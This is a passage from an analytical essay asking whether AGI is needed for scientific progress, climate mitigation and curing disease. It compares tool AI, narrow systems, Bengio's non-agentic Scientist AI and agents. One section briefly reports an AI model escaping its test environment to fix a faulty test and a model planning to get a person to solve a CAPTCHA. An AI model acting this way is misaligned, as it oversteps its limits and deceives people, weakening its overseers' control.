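Being involved at every step takes the chemist time, but it also lets her catch mistakes. Aguirre points out that a job with 20 steps, all of which must go right, succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable. If she caught and fixed half of the errors, the chance of success would rise to about 74%.

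Aguirre acknowledges that under his plan people would wait longer for cures, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks they would lose surprisingly little else. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. If some benefit does need AGI, Aguirre says, people can build AGI later, when they know how to do so safely. That is a reasonable answer for most benefits, but a poor one for a patient who will die in the meantime or a disaster that must be averted sooner.

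### Specialised tools, and the case for breadth

In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus also wants the industry to build tools, but mainly because he thinks general-purpose models don't work well enough. He quotes his New York Times essay, in which he wrote that language models have always made things up and cited a study in which 95% of companies that tried AI pilot projects saw little or no return. He would rather see "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", and gives Waymo's driverless cars and some of Google DeepMind's work as good examples.

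Marcus published this on the same day as the AGI definition he co-wrote, well before Astra, so his evidence about errors is old. The study of companies' AI pilot projects is also weak evidence about science, because a bank that loses money on a chatbot learns very little about whether a general-purpose model could find out why a battery fails. But Marcus claims only that AGI may be the wrong goal for now, and he still thinks it could change the world.

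In the battery project, a tool of the kind he favours might do a single step, such as predicting how the liquid inside reacts with the electrodes, and people would do the rest. This would be much slower than using a general system if the other steps were slow too, but hardly slower if that prediction was the bottleneck.

Aguirre's example of driverless cars shows that a narrow system can act on its own, and that an apparently narrow job can require broad knowledge. He notes that fairly small AI systems can drive with fair reliability, but that driving safely enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the real world. For instance, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street should expect a child to follow it.

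Scientific research may need even more breadth. Suppose a chemist solves the battery problem because she remembers something about rust on ships. A program trained only on batteries could not have made that connection. Passing Hassabis's relativity test would require a similar but much larger leap.

One reply is that people can supply the breadth that narrow systems lack. The team can hire somebody who knows about ships, and most technical progress so far has come from people with wider knowledge using specialised devices. Someone who accepts this might build only narrow AI. Developers would have to make each system separately, which could be slow and expensive. The whole collection might also do less than a superintelligence could, but that doesn't matter if it can do the job in hand.

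The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows in advance which fact from a distant field will matter, and no team can read everything. A broad model trained on text about ships, batteries and many other subjects has an advantage. But it doesn't need the power to order chemicals or run a laboratory to make the suggestion about rust.

### An AI that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called "Scientist AI". It would have general intelligence but lack the other two things an agent needs, goals of its own and the means to act on the world.

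Scientist AI would have two main parts. A "world model" would produce theories to explain the available data and would estimate how probable each one is. An "inference machine" would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the team asked whether cracks in the electrode explain the battery's decline, the system might answer that this is 70% likely and give its reasons.

Scientist AI would also take each sentence in its training text only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. If a manufacturer's brochure says its batteries never crack, the system should take into account who wrote the brochure and why. Today's language models instead learn largely by imitating what people write, and developers then train them to give answers that people like, so they can pick up false beliefs and flatter their users.

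Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The AI forms competing theories from the data and suggests experiments, people carry the experiments out, and the results go back into the data. The AI prefers experiments that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to the theory that the electrode cracks and 50% to the theory that residue builds up on it. The team could do either of two tests:

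- A microscope has a 90% chance of showing cracks if the cracking theory is true, and a 10% chance if the residue theory is true. Seeing cracks would raise the cracking theory from 50% to 90%.
- A thermometer has a 60% chance of showing a warm battery if the cracking theory is true, and a 50% chance if the residue theory is true. A warm battery would raise the cracking theory only to about 55%.

The AI would therefore suggest the microscope. A real project has too many possible experiments to compare this way, so the plan includes training another neural network to propose informative ones. A second copy of Scientist AI would check each proposal for danger.

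People would choose the question, run the microscope and decide what to do about the battery. The AI would propose the hypotheses, design the experiment and work out what the result implies. People would therefore do fewer of the intellectual steps than in Aguirre's version, but still all the physical ones.

An AI that only answers questions can still influence events. For instance, a forecast that a candidate will win might help her win. The designers therefore suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. They also suggest restarting the system for each question, so that it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

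Scientist AI's main limitation is that it couldn't run a laboratory overnight or pursue a project for months by itself. It could also miss the best theory, as human scientists can. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

There are two larger difficulties. First, the 2025 paper is a research plan, which argues that such a system would be safe and capable but doesn't build one at full scale. Second, as the designers point out, someone could quite easily turn the finished system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. The safety of Scientist AI would therefore depend partly on who had a copy.

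Like Drexler's full collection of services, a finished Scientist AI might well count as AGI, at least under definitions that leave out physical action. It is an alternative to autonomous AI more than to general AI. But Bengio and colleagues think that networks specialised in one field might be enough for much of science, at least for now, since most investigations stay within a field. Where a problem needs a more creative generalist, they suggest training narrow systems to copy the relevant abilities of a more powerful general one. The narrow systems could then do the work, but only after someone had built the general one.

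### Would people stop at tools?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI limited to advising people will lose out to AI that acts. He expects agents to be worth more money, and also to be more intelligent because they can act, see what happens and learn how to learn. If he is right about intelligence, a ban on agents could put some discoveries out of reach.

How much human approval slows the work depends on how long the other steps take. Charging a battery 300 times can take months, so waiting an hour for a chemist's approval makes little difference. But if a program can test a new material in a simulation in one second, and a person needs a minute to approve each test, the approvals make the work about 60 times slower. The sensible compromise is to let the program run thousands of simulations by itself but have it ask before it uses the laboratory. The program is then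 an agent within narrow limits, which both Drexler and Aguirre would allow.

Bengio and colleagues answer Gwern differently, arguing that a system can choose good experiments by calculating what it would learn from them, without anyone training it to pursue rewards in the real world. The battery example shows how this could work with two theories and two tests. It would take experiments to find out whether such a system would work as well as an agent on a hard problem.

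Tools may also become agents without anybody intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and another OpenAI model, which thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful language model will stay passive because its maker calls it a tool, but a much weaker reason to worry about AlphaFold, which nobody trained to get around obstacles. The objection is therefore stronger against plans that still use a broad, clever model than against plans that use only narrow ones.

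Competition makes the problem worse. AI companies are building general agents because customers want them, and a company that built only tools could lose business to one that built agents. Drexler expected little pressure to build general agents, since AI services could do the same work and senior people would want to keep making the big decisions. He may still be right about the big decisions, but he seems to have underestimated how much companies would want general agents.

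Aguirre would use the law to make companies pay for any harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even if nobody could prove fault. Companies could escape this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Caps on computing power would stop anyone from building much more powerful systems. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips, but the plan still needs governments to agree, eventually including most of the important ones.

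These are serious objections to a policy of building only tools, but they are much weaker evidence that tools wouldn't be enough. Most commuters who can afford a car prefer it to a bicycle, but that doesn't show that they couldn't cycle to work. Only Gwern's claim about intelligence bears directly on whether tools would be enough, and it matters most when a problem is very hard or the deadline is close.

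### Specialised, general or both?

In practice, narrow programs and general-purpose models can be used together. A general-purpose model can read the literature, call a specialised program to make a prediction, and explain the answer to a chemist. Aguirre suggests another combination, in which a developer with a fixed computing budget could spend half on general training and half on training for one narrow range of tasks. The resulting system might be superhuman at those tasks and nearly human in general ability.

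Specialised systems can take very little computing power to train. Aguirre says that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. This shows that a scientific breakthrough doesn't always need an enormous model, but it doesn't show which design is better, because the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's results in programming contests are some evidence in favour of general systems, though not conclusive.

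A fairer test would give three teams the same money, laboratory time and number of chemists. One team would have only specialised programs, another only a general-purpose model, and the third a general-purpose model that could call the specialised programs. The judges would count each team's working improvements to the battery and the hours people spent on them.

If the combined system beat the general-purpose model alone, the specialised programs would have helped, and if it beat the specialised programs alone, the general-purpose model's breadth would have helped. Neither result would show that the battery needs AGI, because every team would be using existing systems. The test could support that claim only if all three teams failed, and even then they might have failed for lack of time or data.

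### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

Narrow AI systems aren't necessarily safe, though people who prefer such tools sometimes write as if they were. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon doesn't need AGI, only a model that is very good at biology. It makes much the same argument about large cyberattacks, and predicts that the first society-wide AI risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else. It offers no measurements, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. But the basic point is hard to dispute, because a program that predicts which changes would make a virus less harmful has probably learned something about which changes would make it more harmful.

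Aguirre agrees, and would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive. He also wants tight limits on which powerful systems companies release for anyone to modify, because users can probably remove the safeguards. His caps on computing power wouldn't be enough without these rules. If AlphaFold needed only a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, a dangerous biology model could stay below any cap meant for AGI.

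The comparison with AGI should include the risks of narrow tools. The invented figures used earlier, a total risk of 6% with the best other methods and 7% with AGI, assumed that the other methods carried no danger of their own. If those methods included narrow biology tools with a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, both options would carry a total risk of about 7%. This isn't an argument for building AGI, since an AGI that could do everything could also do virology.

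## Does stopping climate change depend on AGI?

Hassabis and Schmidt both used climate change as their example. It is a good test of the claim because scientists were debating whether stopping it required new technology long before anyone suggested that AGI would supply that technology.

In November 2002 *Science* published a study of carbon-free energy by a team under Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University. *Scientists Tackle the Question* (2002), an announcement from the time, reports the study's conclusion that no existing energy source, or combination of sources, could adequately replace fossil fuels, so the world needed massive research. Hoffert's team hoped for technologies such as fusion, artificial photosynthesis and solar power stations in space. President George W. Bush's government was saying something similar. Grist's *Climate Stability Possible with Current Technology,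 Researchers Say* quotes his energy secretary on the need for "revolutionary technologies".

In 2004, the Princeton scientists Pacala and Socolow replied in the same journal with *Stabilization Wedges*. They agreed that the world would need revolutionary technologies in the second half of the century, but argued that until then people could solve the problem "simply by scaling up what we already know how to do".

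### Counting in wedges

In 2004, the world was emitting about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Pacala and Socolow expected emissions to double by 2054 if nobody made a special effort to limit them. If people instead held emissions steady for fifty years and then cut them, carbon dioxide in the air would stay near 500 parts per million, less than double the pre-industrial level. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat line is a triangle, which Pacala and Socolow divided into seven equal "wedges".

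A wedge is an activity that avoids no emissions at first, then steadily more each year, reaching 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year after fifty years. Over the fifty years it avoids ½ × 50 × 1 = 25 billion tonnes. Seven wedges avoid 175 billion tonnes, a third of what the world would otherwise emit.

Pacala and Socolow listed fifteen options that could each supply at least one wedge. One was to double the fuel economy of 2 billion cars, from 30 to 60 miles per gallon. Another was to fit 800 gigawatts (GW) of coal plants with carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide for storage underground. They doubted that any option could do even half the job alone, but not all fifteen were needed.

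They left costs aside but expected most wedges to need a price on carbon. In *Wedges reaffirmed*, Socolow (2011) says the paper "assumes that the world wishes to act decisively". The two men were therefore claiming that people already had the capabilities they needed, without predicting that people would use them.

People have used some of them far more than others. The last column below gives rounded capacity at the end of 2024.

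| Option | Needed for one wedge by 2054 | Capacity in 2004 | Capacity in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2,000 GW | 3 GW | about 2,000 GW |
| Wind turbines | 2,000 GW | 40 GW | about 1,100 GW |
| Nuclear power | 700 GW more than in 2004 | about 350 GW | about 375 GW |

Solar reached the capacity in the paper thirty years early. It isn't yet a full wedge, because Pacala and Socolow assumed that 3 GW of panels would replace 1 GW of coal, and real panels produce less electricity than that. Solar generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, and a wedge takes roughly 5,500. Carbon capture is much further behind. A wedge would need 3,500 storage projects the size of Sleipner in the North Sea, and the world's capture plants can now handle about as much carbon dioxide as 45 Sleipners. Oil companies use much of that carbon dioxide to push out more oil.

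Meanwhile the world kept burning coal, and demand for energy grew. The Global Carbon Project's annual count put fossil emissions for 2025 at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon. The paper's projection for a world that made no special effort to cut emissions was 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon that year. Emissions have followed that projection closely, and the difference arises because the paper's starting figure was a little low. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton’s Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* cites a 2021 review that found the world on course for only about 1.5 of the seven wedges.

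### Who was right?

In June 2026 Drilled, a news outlet that covers the fossil fuel industry, and ProPublica reported that the oil company BP helped shape the wedges paper. BP gave Princeton about $15 million for the programme that produced it. BP's staff commented on drafts, and its chief executive suggested the word "wedge". His climate adviser tried to add doubts about climate science, but Pacala and Socolow refused. In The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’* (2026), the two scientists call the criticism "without merit and in error". Pacala and Socolow disclosed in the paper's notes that BP and Ford paid for the programme, but not how closely BP had worked on the text.

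Carbon capture is the weakest part of the paper, and the part BP had most to gain from. Pacala and Socolow described all fifteen options as already deployed at industrial scale, but Drilled found no expert who could recall a commercial power plant using carbon capture at the time. Without the three options that depend on it, twelve remain for the seven wedges, so the main argument still holds.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised the wedges since 2008, makes a better objection in *Another Pillar of Climate Advocacy Collapses* (2026). He points out that solar and wind power became cheap through decades of research, larger factories and government support, so the world did need innovation. Solar panels already worked in 2004, but few people would have installed them on a large scale at that year's prices. Pielke also calls the paper "ghost-written", which goes further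 than the investigation did.

He is right about this, but it helps the case for AGI very little. Even if Hoffert was right in 2002 that the world needed better technology, much of it has since come from engineers, Chinese factories and German subsidies. Anyone who thinks the remaining technology needs AGI has to explain how it differs from what has already been developed.

The goal has also become harder. Pacala and Socolow wanted to hold emissions level, but warming stops, roughly, only when net emissions reach zero. Johnson and Staffell (2026), in *Democratizing climate change mitigation pathways using modernized stabilization wedges*, therefore use a new wedge, which grows steadily over thirty years to avoid 2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2050. Keeping warming to 1.5°C, the stricter goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, takes about 20 of these on top of the 17 they expect from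 current policies. They describe 36 ways to get a wedge, such as halving food waste or supplying about another 7% of the world's electricity from wind, solar or nuclear power.

Johnson and Staffell calculate that about 6.9 trillion combinations of options could reach 20 wedges, since many of the options can supply more than one wedge. This weakens any claim that one particular technology is necessary. Most of those combinations would be unpopular, though, because they include steps such as giving up 70% of air travel.

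### What is missing from the path to net zero?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has tried to estimate how much cutting emissions depends on technology that nobody can buy yet. In 2021 it published a path to net-zero emissions from energy by 2050. Nearly all of the cuts needed by 2030 came from products already for sale. But by 2050, almost half of the reductions would come from technologies at the "demonstration or prototype" phase, as Axios' *IEA analysis charts "narrow" pathway to Paris climate goal* (2021) reports. In the agency's 2023 update, that share fell to around 35%, according to IEA's *The path to limiting global warming to 1.5 °C has narrowed*.

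In these figures, a technology can count as "not on the market" even if a prototype already works. A steel mill that uses hydrogen instead of coal counts even if a pilot plant already makes good steel, and so does a ship engine that burns ammonia on a test bench. People often miss this. Grist reports that John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, told the BBC in 2021 that half of the cuts would come from technologies "we don't yet have", which sounds as if nobody has invented them. Somebody still has to show that these technologies work at full size, at a price that customers will pay. That is difficult, and some will fail, but it is a different problem from not knowing what to build.

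The fall from nearly half to 35% in two years also shows how quickly a technology can leave the list. One of the agency's examples was the first commercial sodium-ion battery, which was developed without AGI.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported in April 2022 that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. Measures costing under $20 a tonne made up more than half of that potential. Emissions in 2019 were about 59 billion tonnes, so on these figures halving them would cost less than $1.8 trillion a year, or under 2% of the world economy. Half of the time between the report and 2030 has now passed, so governments can no longer achieve the full cut by then. The estimate still shows that known methods could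 have achieved it if the world had been willing to use them.

Solar power and batteries have also kept getting cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 90% lower than in 2010. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found in December 2025 that an average lithium-ion battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour, down from more than $1,000 in 2010.

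Most of the fall in solar prices came from making more panels. As a rule of thumb, the price of panels drops by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. Going from 3 GW to 2,000 GW takes a little over nine doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself nine times is 0.13, so the rule predicts a fall of about 87%. The actual fall was larger. A major discovery could make prices fall faster, and so could larger orders for panels.

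### How much could AI cut emissions?

The IEA's *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, estimates that if firms widely adopted existing AI applications, carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 would be 1.4 billion tonnes lower, equal to about 5% of emissions from energy. These applications include programs that adjust the heating in buildings, find faults in power grids and tune industrial equipment. The agency warns that nothing currently ensures this adoption, because firms often lack the data, skills or incentive. People might also travel more if AI made driving easier, which would offset some of the reduction.

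Nicholas Stern, an economist who led a well-known British review of the costs of climate change, and his colleagues are more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), they estimate that AI could cut annual emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. They assume that AI helps wind and solar plants produce more, helps food companies develop meat substitutes that people like, and makes electric and shared cars more attractive. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about food, which is reasonable because nobody knows how many people would replace beef with a very good substitute.

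Neither estimate requires AGI. The IEA counts applications that already exist, and Stern's team mostly has in mind better forecasting, design and discovery of the kind narrow systems do now. Both estimates depend on people using the results.

A new wedge that grows steadily to 2 billion tonnes by 2050 should avoid about 1 billion tonnes in 2035. The IEA's estimate for AI is therefore worth roughly 1.4 wedges and Stern's roughly 3 to 5, while the world needs 20 beyond current policies. Some of AI's contribution would also overlap with other wedges. For example, the emissions avoided when AI makes a wind farm more productive also count towards the wind wedge. So AI could help substantially, perhaps about as much as one of the major clean technologies, but most of the emissions cuts would still have to come from elsewhere.

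These figures don't set a limit on what AGI could do. The IEA explicitly leaves out breakthroughs that AI might produce, and an AGI that discovered a cheap way to make cement without emissions could exceed all of its estimates. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the effect of such breakthroughs. A supporter of AGI can fairly call the IEA's estimates too low for the system they have in mind, but they can't also use those estimates as evidence for that system.

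### What AI emits

Data centres, which run AI and most other online services, used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI*. The agency expected their use to more than double to about 945 TWh by 2030, mainly because of AI. Generating their electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the time of the report, and the agency projected about 300 million tonnes in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows especially fast.

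On the IEA's figures, AI could cut emissions by several times what data centres emit, but only the electricity use is nearly certain. Data centres would emit more in 2035 than AI saved if firms achieved less than about a fifth of the possible 1.4 billion tonnes of savings, or less than about a third if AI grew especially fast. This comparison slightly overstates AI's emissions, since data centres also handle email and films. Stern's team gives a wider range for the emissions added by AI's own power use, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035, but its estimate of the savings is still at least twice as large.

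The systems that save energy are also mostly different from the ones that use it. A program that adjusts an office's heating needs very little computing, while most of the growth in demand comes from training and running large general-purpose models. A government could therefore get most of the savings the IEA describes without most of the new data centres. Justifying the electricity for AGI requires pointing to benefits that programs like the heating one can't provide.

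Even the higher figure for data centres, 500 million tonnes, would be only a little over 1% of today's fossil emissions, which is a poor reason to call AI a climate disaster. A new data centre can still cause a serious local problem when a utility keeps an old coal plant open to supply it.

### If countries will not cooperate

Schmidt thinks the world will miss its climate goals, and he is almost certainly right about the 1.5°C goal. The Global Carbon Project estimated at the end of 2025 that for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit only about 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about four years of emissions at the current rate. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Drilled that meeting goals to limit warming had become "functionally impossible". Even an AGI that arrived tomorrow probably couldn't save the 1.5°C goal, because it would have hardly any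 time to replace the world's power stations, cars and furnaces.

Less strict goals allow more time. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Limiting warming to 2°C or 2.5°C would be far better. These goals may leave time to develop advanced AI, but they also leave time to finish the hydrogen steel mill.

The more interesting claim is that the world needs AGI because it can't rely on countries agreeing to cut emissions. Cutting emissions costs each country money, and most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each one would like the others to do it. Thirty years of negotiations haven't solved this. If clean energy were cheaper than coal everywhere, though, countries would switch to it out of self-interest, without negotiating. On this view, AGI is the quickest way to get the technology that would make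 clean energy that cheap.

Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. The IEA's 2021 path required the world to install 630 GW of solar a year by 2030, Axios reports, and by one industry count the world installed about 600 GW in 2024. Pakistan imported enormous numbers of Chinese panels because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, regardless of what its diplomats had promised. Governments did subsidise the early panels, but only a few had to. Inside Climate News' *New Report Marks a Decade of Progress, Challenges on Global Decarbonization* says that climate action has sped up dramatically since the Paris Agreement but still falls far short. Systems Change Lab (2025) found that none of 45 measures of progress was on track for its 2030 target.

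Cheap technology doesn't remove the need for politics, though. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* points out that clean energy may be cheaper than a new coal plant and still lose to an existing one, because the owner has already paid to build it. Suppose electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new solar plant and 7 cents from a new coal plant. If fuel and wages at an old coal plant cost only 3 cents, its owner will keep running it. To close that plant, solar would have to fall below 3 cents, or a government would have to tax the plant or order it shut. And even if solar power is cheap at noon, meeting demand on a winter evening takes batteries or another source.

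Financing is another obstacle in poorer countries. Down To Earth reports that the IEA's 2023 update found emerging and developing economies other than China lagging badly in using clean technology. A solar plant costs a lot to build and almost nothing to run, so the price of its electricity depends heavily on interest rates. If a company in Kenya has to borrow at 12% and one in Germany at 4%, the same panels produce much more expensive electricity in Kenya. Loan guarantees could narrow that gap without any new invention.

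Some emissions cuts also can't pay for themselves. A cement plant that captures its carbon dioxide will nearly always cost more than one that doesn't, because it has to buy and run extra equipment. Its owner will capture the gas only if a law or a customer requires it, or a subsidy covers the cost. An AGI might invent a different cement that is cheaper and emits nothing, which would make politics matter less. That is probably the best candidate for a breakthrough of this kind, but several firms are already testing such cements.

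If countries won't cooperate at all, very cheap clean energy would still cut emissions a lot, perhaps including most of those from electricity and cars. This supports spending more on energy research and using AI where it helps, but it doesn't show that the research will fail without AGI.

### What are the missing technologies waiting for?

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from producing net electricity. Another design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold very hot gas in place.

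Fusion does still need some new ideas. Nobody has shown which materials can survive for years beside a working reactor, or how to make enough of one of its fuels, tritium. AI is already helping. In 2022, Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a narrow AI system to control the magnets of a real tokamak, a type of fusion device. But researchers still have to test steel under neutron bombardment to find out how a reactor wall ages over time. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, but some would still take years.

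Even if fusion succeeded, it would come late. As of late 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the best-funded fusion companies, planned to switch on its test reactor in 2027 and open a 400-megawatt plant in the early 2030s. A wedge of the original size would take 1,750 such plants, or 700 GW. Fusion could be excellent for the second half of the century, but the world doesn't have to wait for it, because ordinary nuclear reactors also run at night and emit almost no carbon. If cost or local opposition keeps those reactors from being built, fusion plants may face some of the same difficulties.

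Materials research may no longer be short of suggestions. In 2023 GNoME, a narrow AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted that about 380,000 crystals would be stable. Two chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Someone still has to make a material, test whether it works as predicted and lasts, and work out how to produce it by the tonne. A more capable AI would choose better candidates, which could save years, and laboratory robots would help too.

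Carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, has perhaps the strongest case for needing new ideas. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of air, so machines have to move a lot of air to capture it, and today's plants typically cost several hundred dollars or more per tonne captured. A better capture chemical could cut that cost considerably. But the largest plant yet built, Stratos in Texas, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes a year, so removing 1 billion tonnes a year would still take 2,000 plants of that size. A government, or a company acting voluntarily, would also have to pay for the removal, because the plant's owner earns nothing from cleaner air.

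A lack of money is also holding up more ordinary projects. The IEA estimated that governments needed to raise at least $90 billion by 2026 to complete a set of demonstration projects for technologies that could be ready by 2030. Some governments promised large sums, but in May 2025 the US energy department cancelled $3.7 billion of awards, including several for cleaner cement and carbon capture projects that already had designs.

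Permits and power lines are a similar bottleneck. At the end of 2024, plants and batteries totaling about 2,300 GW were waiting for permission to connect to the US grid, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Many of these projects would not be built even if approved, since developers often apply for several sites and keep one. AI may speed up the studies grid operators do before connecting a plant, but it can't make landowners accept power lines, and transformer manufacturers have long waiting lists.

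AGI combined with capable robots could relieve some of these problems by building faster and more cheaply. This claim goes further than Hassabis's, because his definition of AGI covers only cognitive abilities. Factories would also have to make the robots, and construction would still need the same permits.

### Cooling the planet directly

Solar geoengineering, the sulphate cooling that Crutzen wrote about, needs no AI, so anyone who calls AGI the last resort for climate change has to compare the two. Aircraft would most likely release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into sulphate particles. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

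Wake Smith, who studies the logistics of solar geoengineering, estimated in 2020 that each degree of cooling would cost around $18 billion a year, which a single large country could afford. Airlines have no aircraft that can carry heavy loads high enough, but engineers know in principle how to build one. The argument that countries won't cooperate therefore counts against the need for AGI here, since solar geoengineering is one of the few climate measures that doesn't require cooperation.

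That is also what makes it frightening. One country could change the rainfall of another, and nobody has agreed who would decide how much to cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, so people would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide was still high, the planet would warm very quickly. Sulphates would also slow the recovery of the ozone layer, and they do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic. They can hold down the temperature while people cut emissions, but they are a bad substitute for those cuts.

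Research is still at an early stage, and governments disagree about whether it should continue. Harvard abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor tests, and the private company Stardust raised $60 million to develop its own particles. Florida made the practice a crime that same year.

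Solar geoengineering matters to the claim that AGI is necessary, even if nobody should ever use it. Suppose a rapid rise in temperature would ruin harvests, and the other methods have failed. AGI would be necessary only if it were more likely than stratospheric sulphates to bring the temperature down in time. Sulphates would probably start to work within a year. An AGI's new power stations would only slow the warming, because the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there, and an AGI asked for a faster method might well recommend sulphates.

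Someone could reasonably prefer AGI because they consider geoengineering too dangerous. They would then be rejecting an available method because of its risks, and they would have to count the risks of AGI too. As Gardiner argued, people are also not yet left with only two desperate choices.

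## Does curing disease and ageing depend on AGI?

Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease or stop ageing, so it is much easier to argue that a capability is missing here than it was for climate change or public debt. But many people die of diseases that doctors can already cure. Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, although a six-month course of antibiotics cures most patients. Many of those who died did so because they weren't diagnosed, couldn't get the drugs or couldn't finish the course. An AI that designed a better antibiotic would help, especially against resistant strains, but someone would still have to get the drug to patients.

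Researchers also keep finding new cures without AGI. Until about 2014, hepatitis C was a lifelong infection for most people who caught it. Pills taken for two or three months now cure more than 95% of patients. Anyone who says curing disease depends on AGI therefore has to say which diseases they mean, and why the methods that cured others won't work on them.

### Where the time goes

Making a drug usually starts with a target, typically a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is strong enough, lasts long enough in the body and doesn't affect other proteins. Researchers then test its safety in cells and animals before starting three phases of human trials. In Phase I, they usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In Phase II, they give it to perhaps a hundred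 or more patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients.

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times and success rates for each step:

| Step | Time (years) | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Turn it into a promising candidate | 1.5 | 75% |
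| Improve the candidate | 2 | 85% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% |

The steps add up to 13.5 years, not counting finding the target, which can take decades. Multiplying their success rates gives a project about a 4% chance of producing a drug, or 12% if it reaches human trials. For 2011 to 2020, a trade group put the success rate of drugs entering trials lower, at 8%.

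If an AI did all the chemistry overnight, it would save the first 4.5 years of drug development, but the other nine would remain. Choosing better targets would probably help more. Two-thirds of drugs fail in Phase II, most often because they don't work well enough. A molecule may act on its target as intended, but the target matters less to the disease than the chemists thought. If biologists understood diseases well enough to double the Phase II success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would take just as long.

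More intelligence should help researchers choose drug targets, but genetic evidence already does. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. That evidence comes largely from sequencing many people and comparing their medical records.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei made the best-known case for much faster progress in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and companies could run millions of copies at ten or more times human speed. Such a system would far exceed the less demanding definitions of AGI.

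Amodei borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. On a small field, a second farmer adds a lot, but a fiftieth adds hardly anything because the farm is short of land. Amodei asks the same about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people would get done if they were cleverer, and what would hold them back. The limits he lists include experiments that take a fixed time, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit even a very clever AI at first, but expects it to get around some of them over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that produce data faster.

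He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries drive much of the progress. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. The same few scientists also tend to make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. By then, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, and people might live to about 150.

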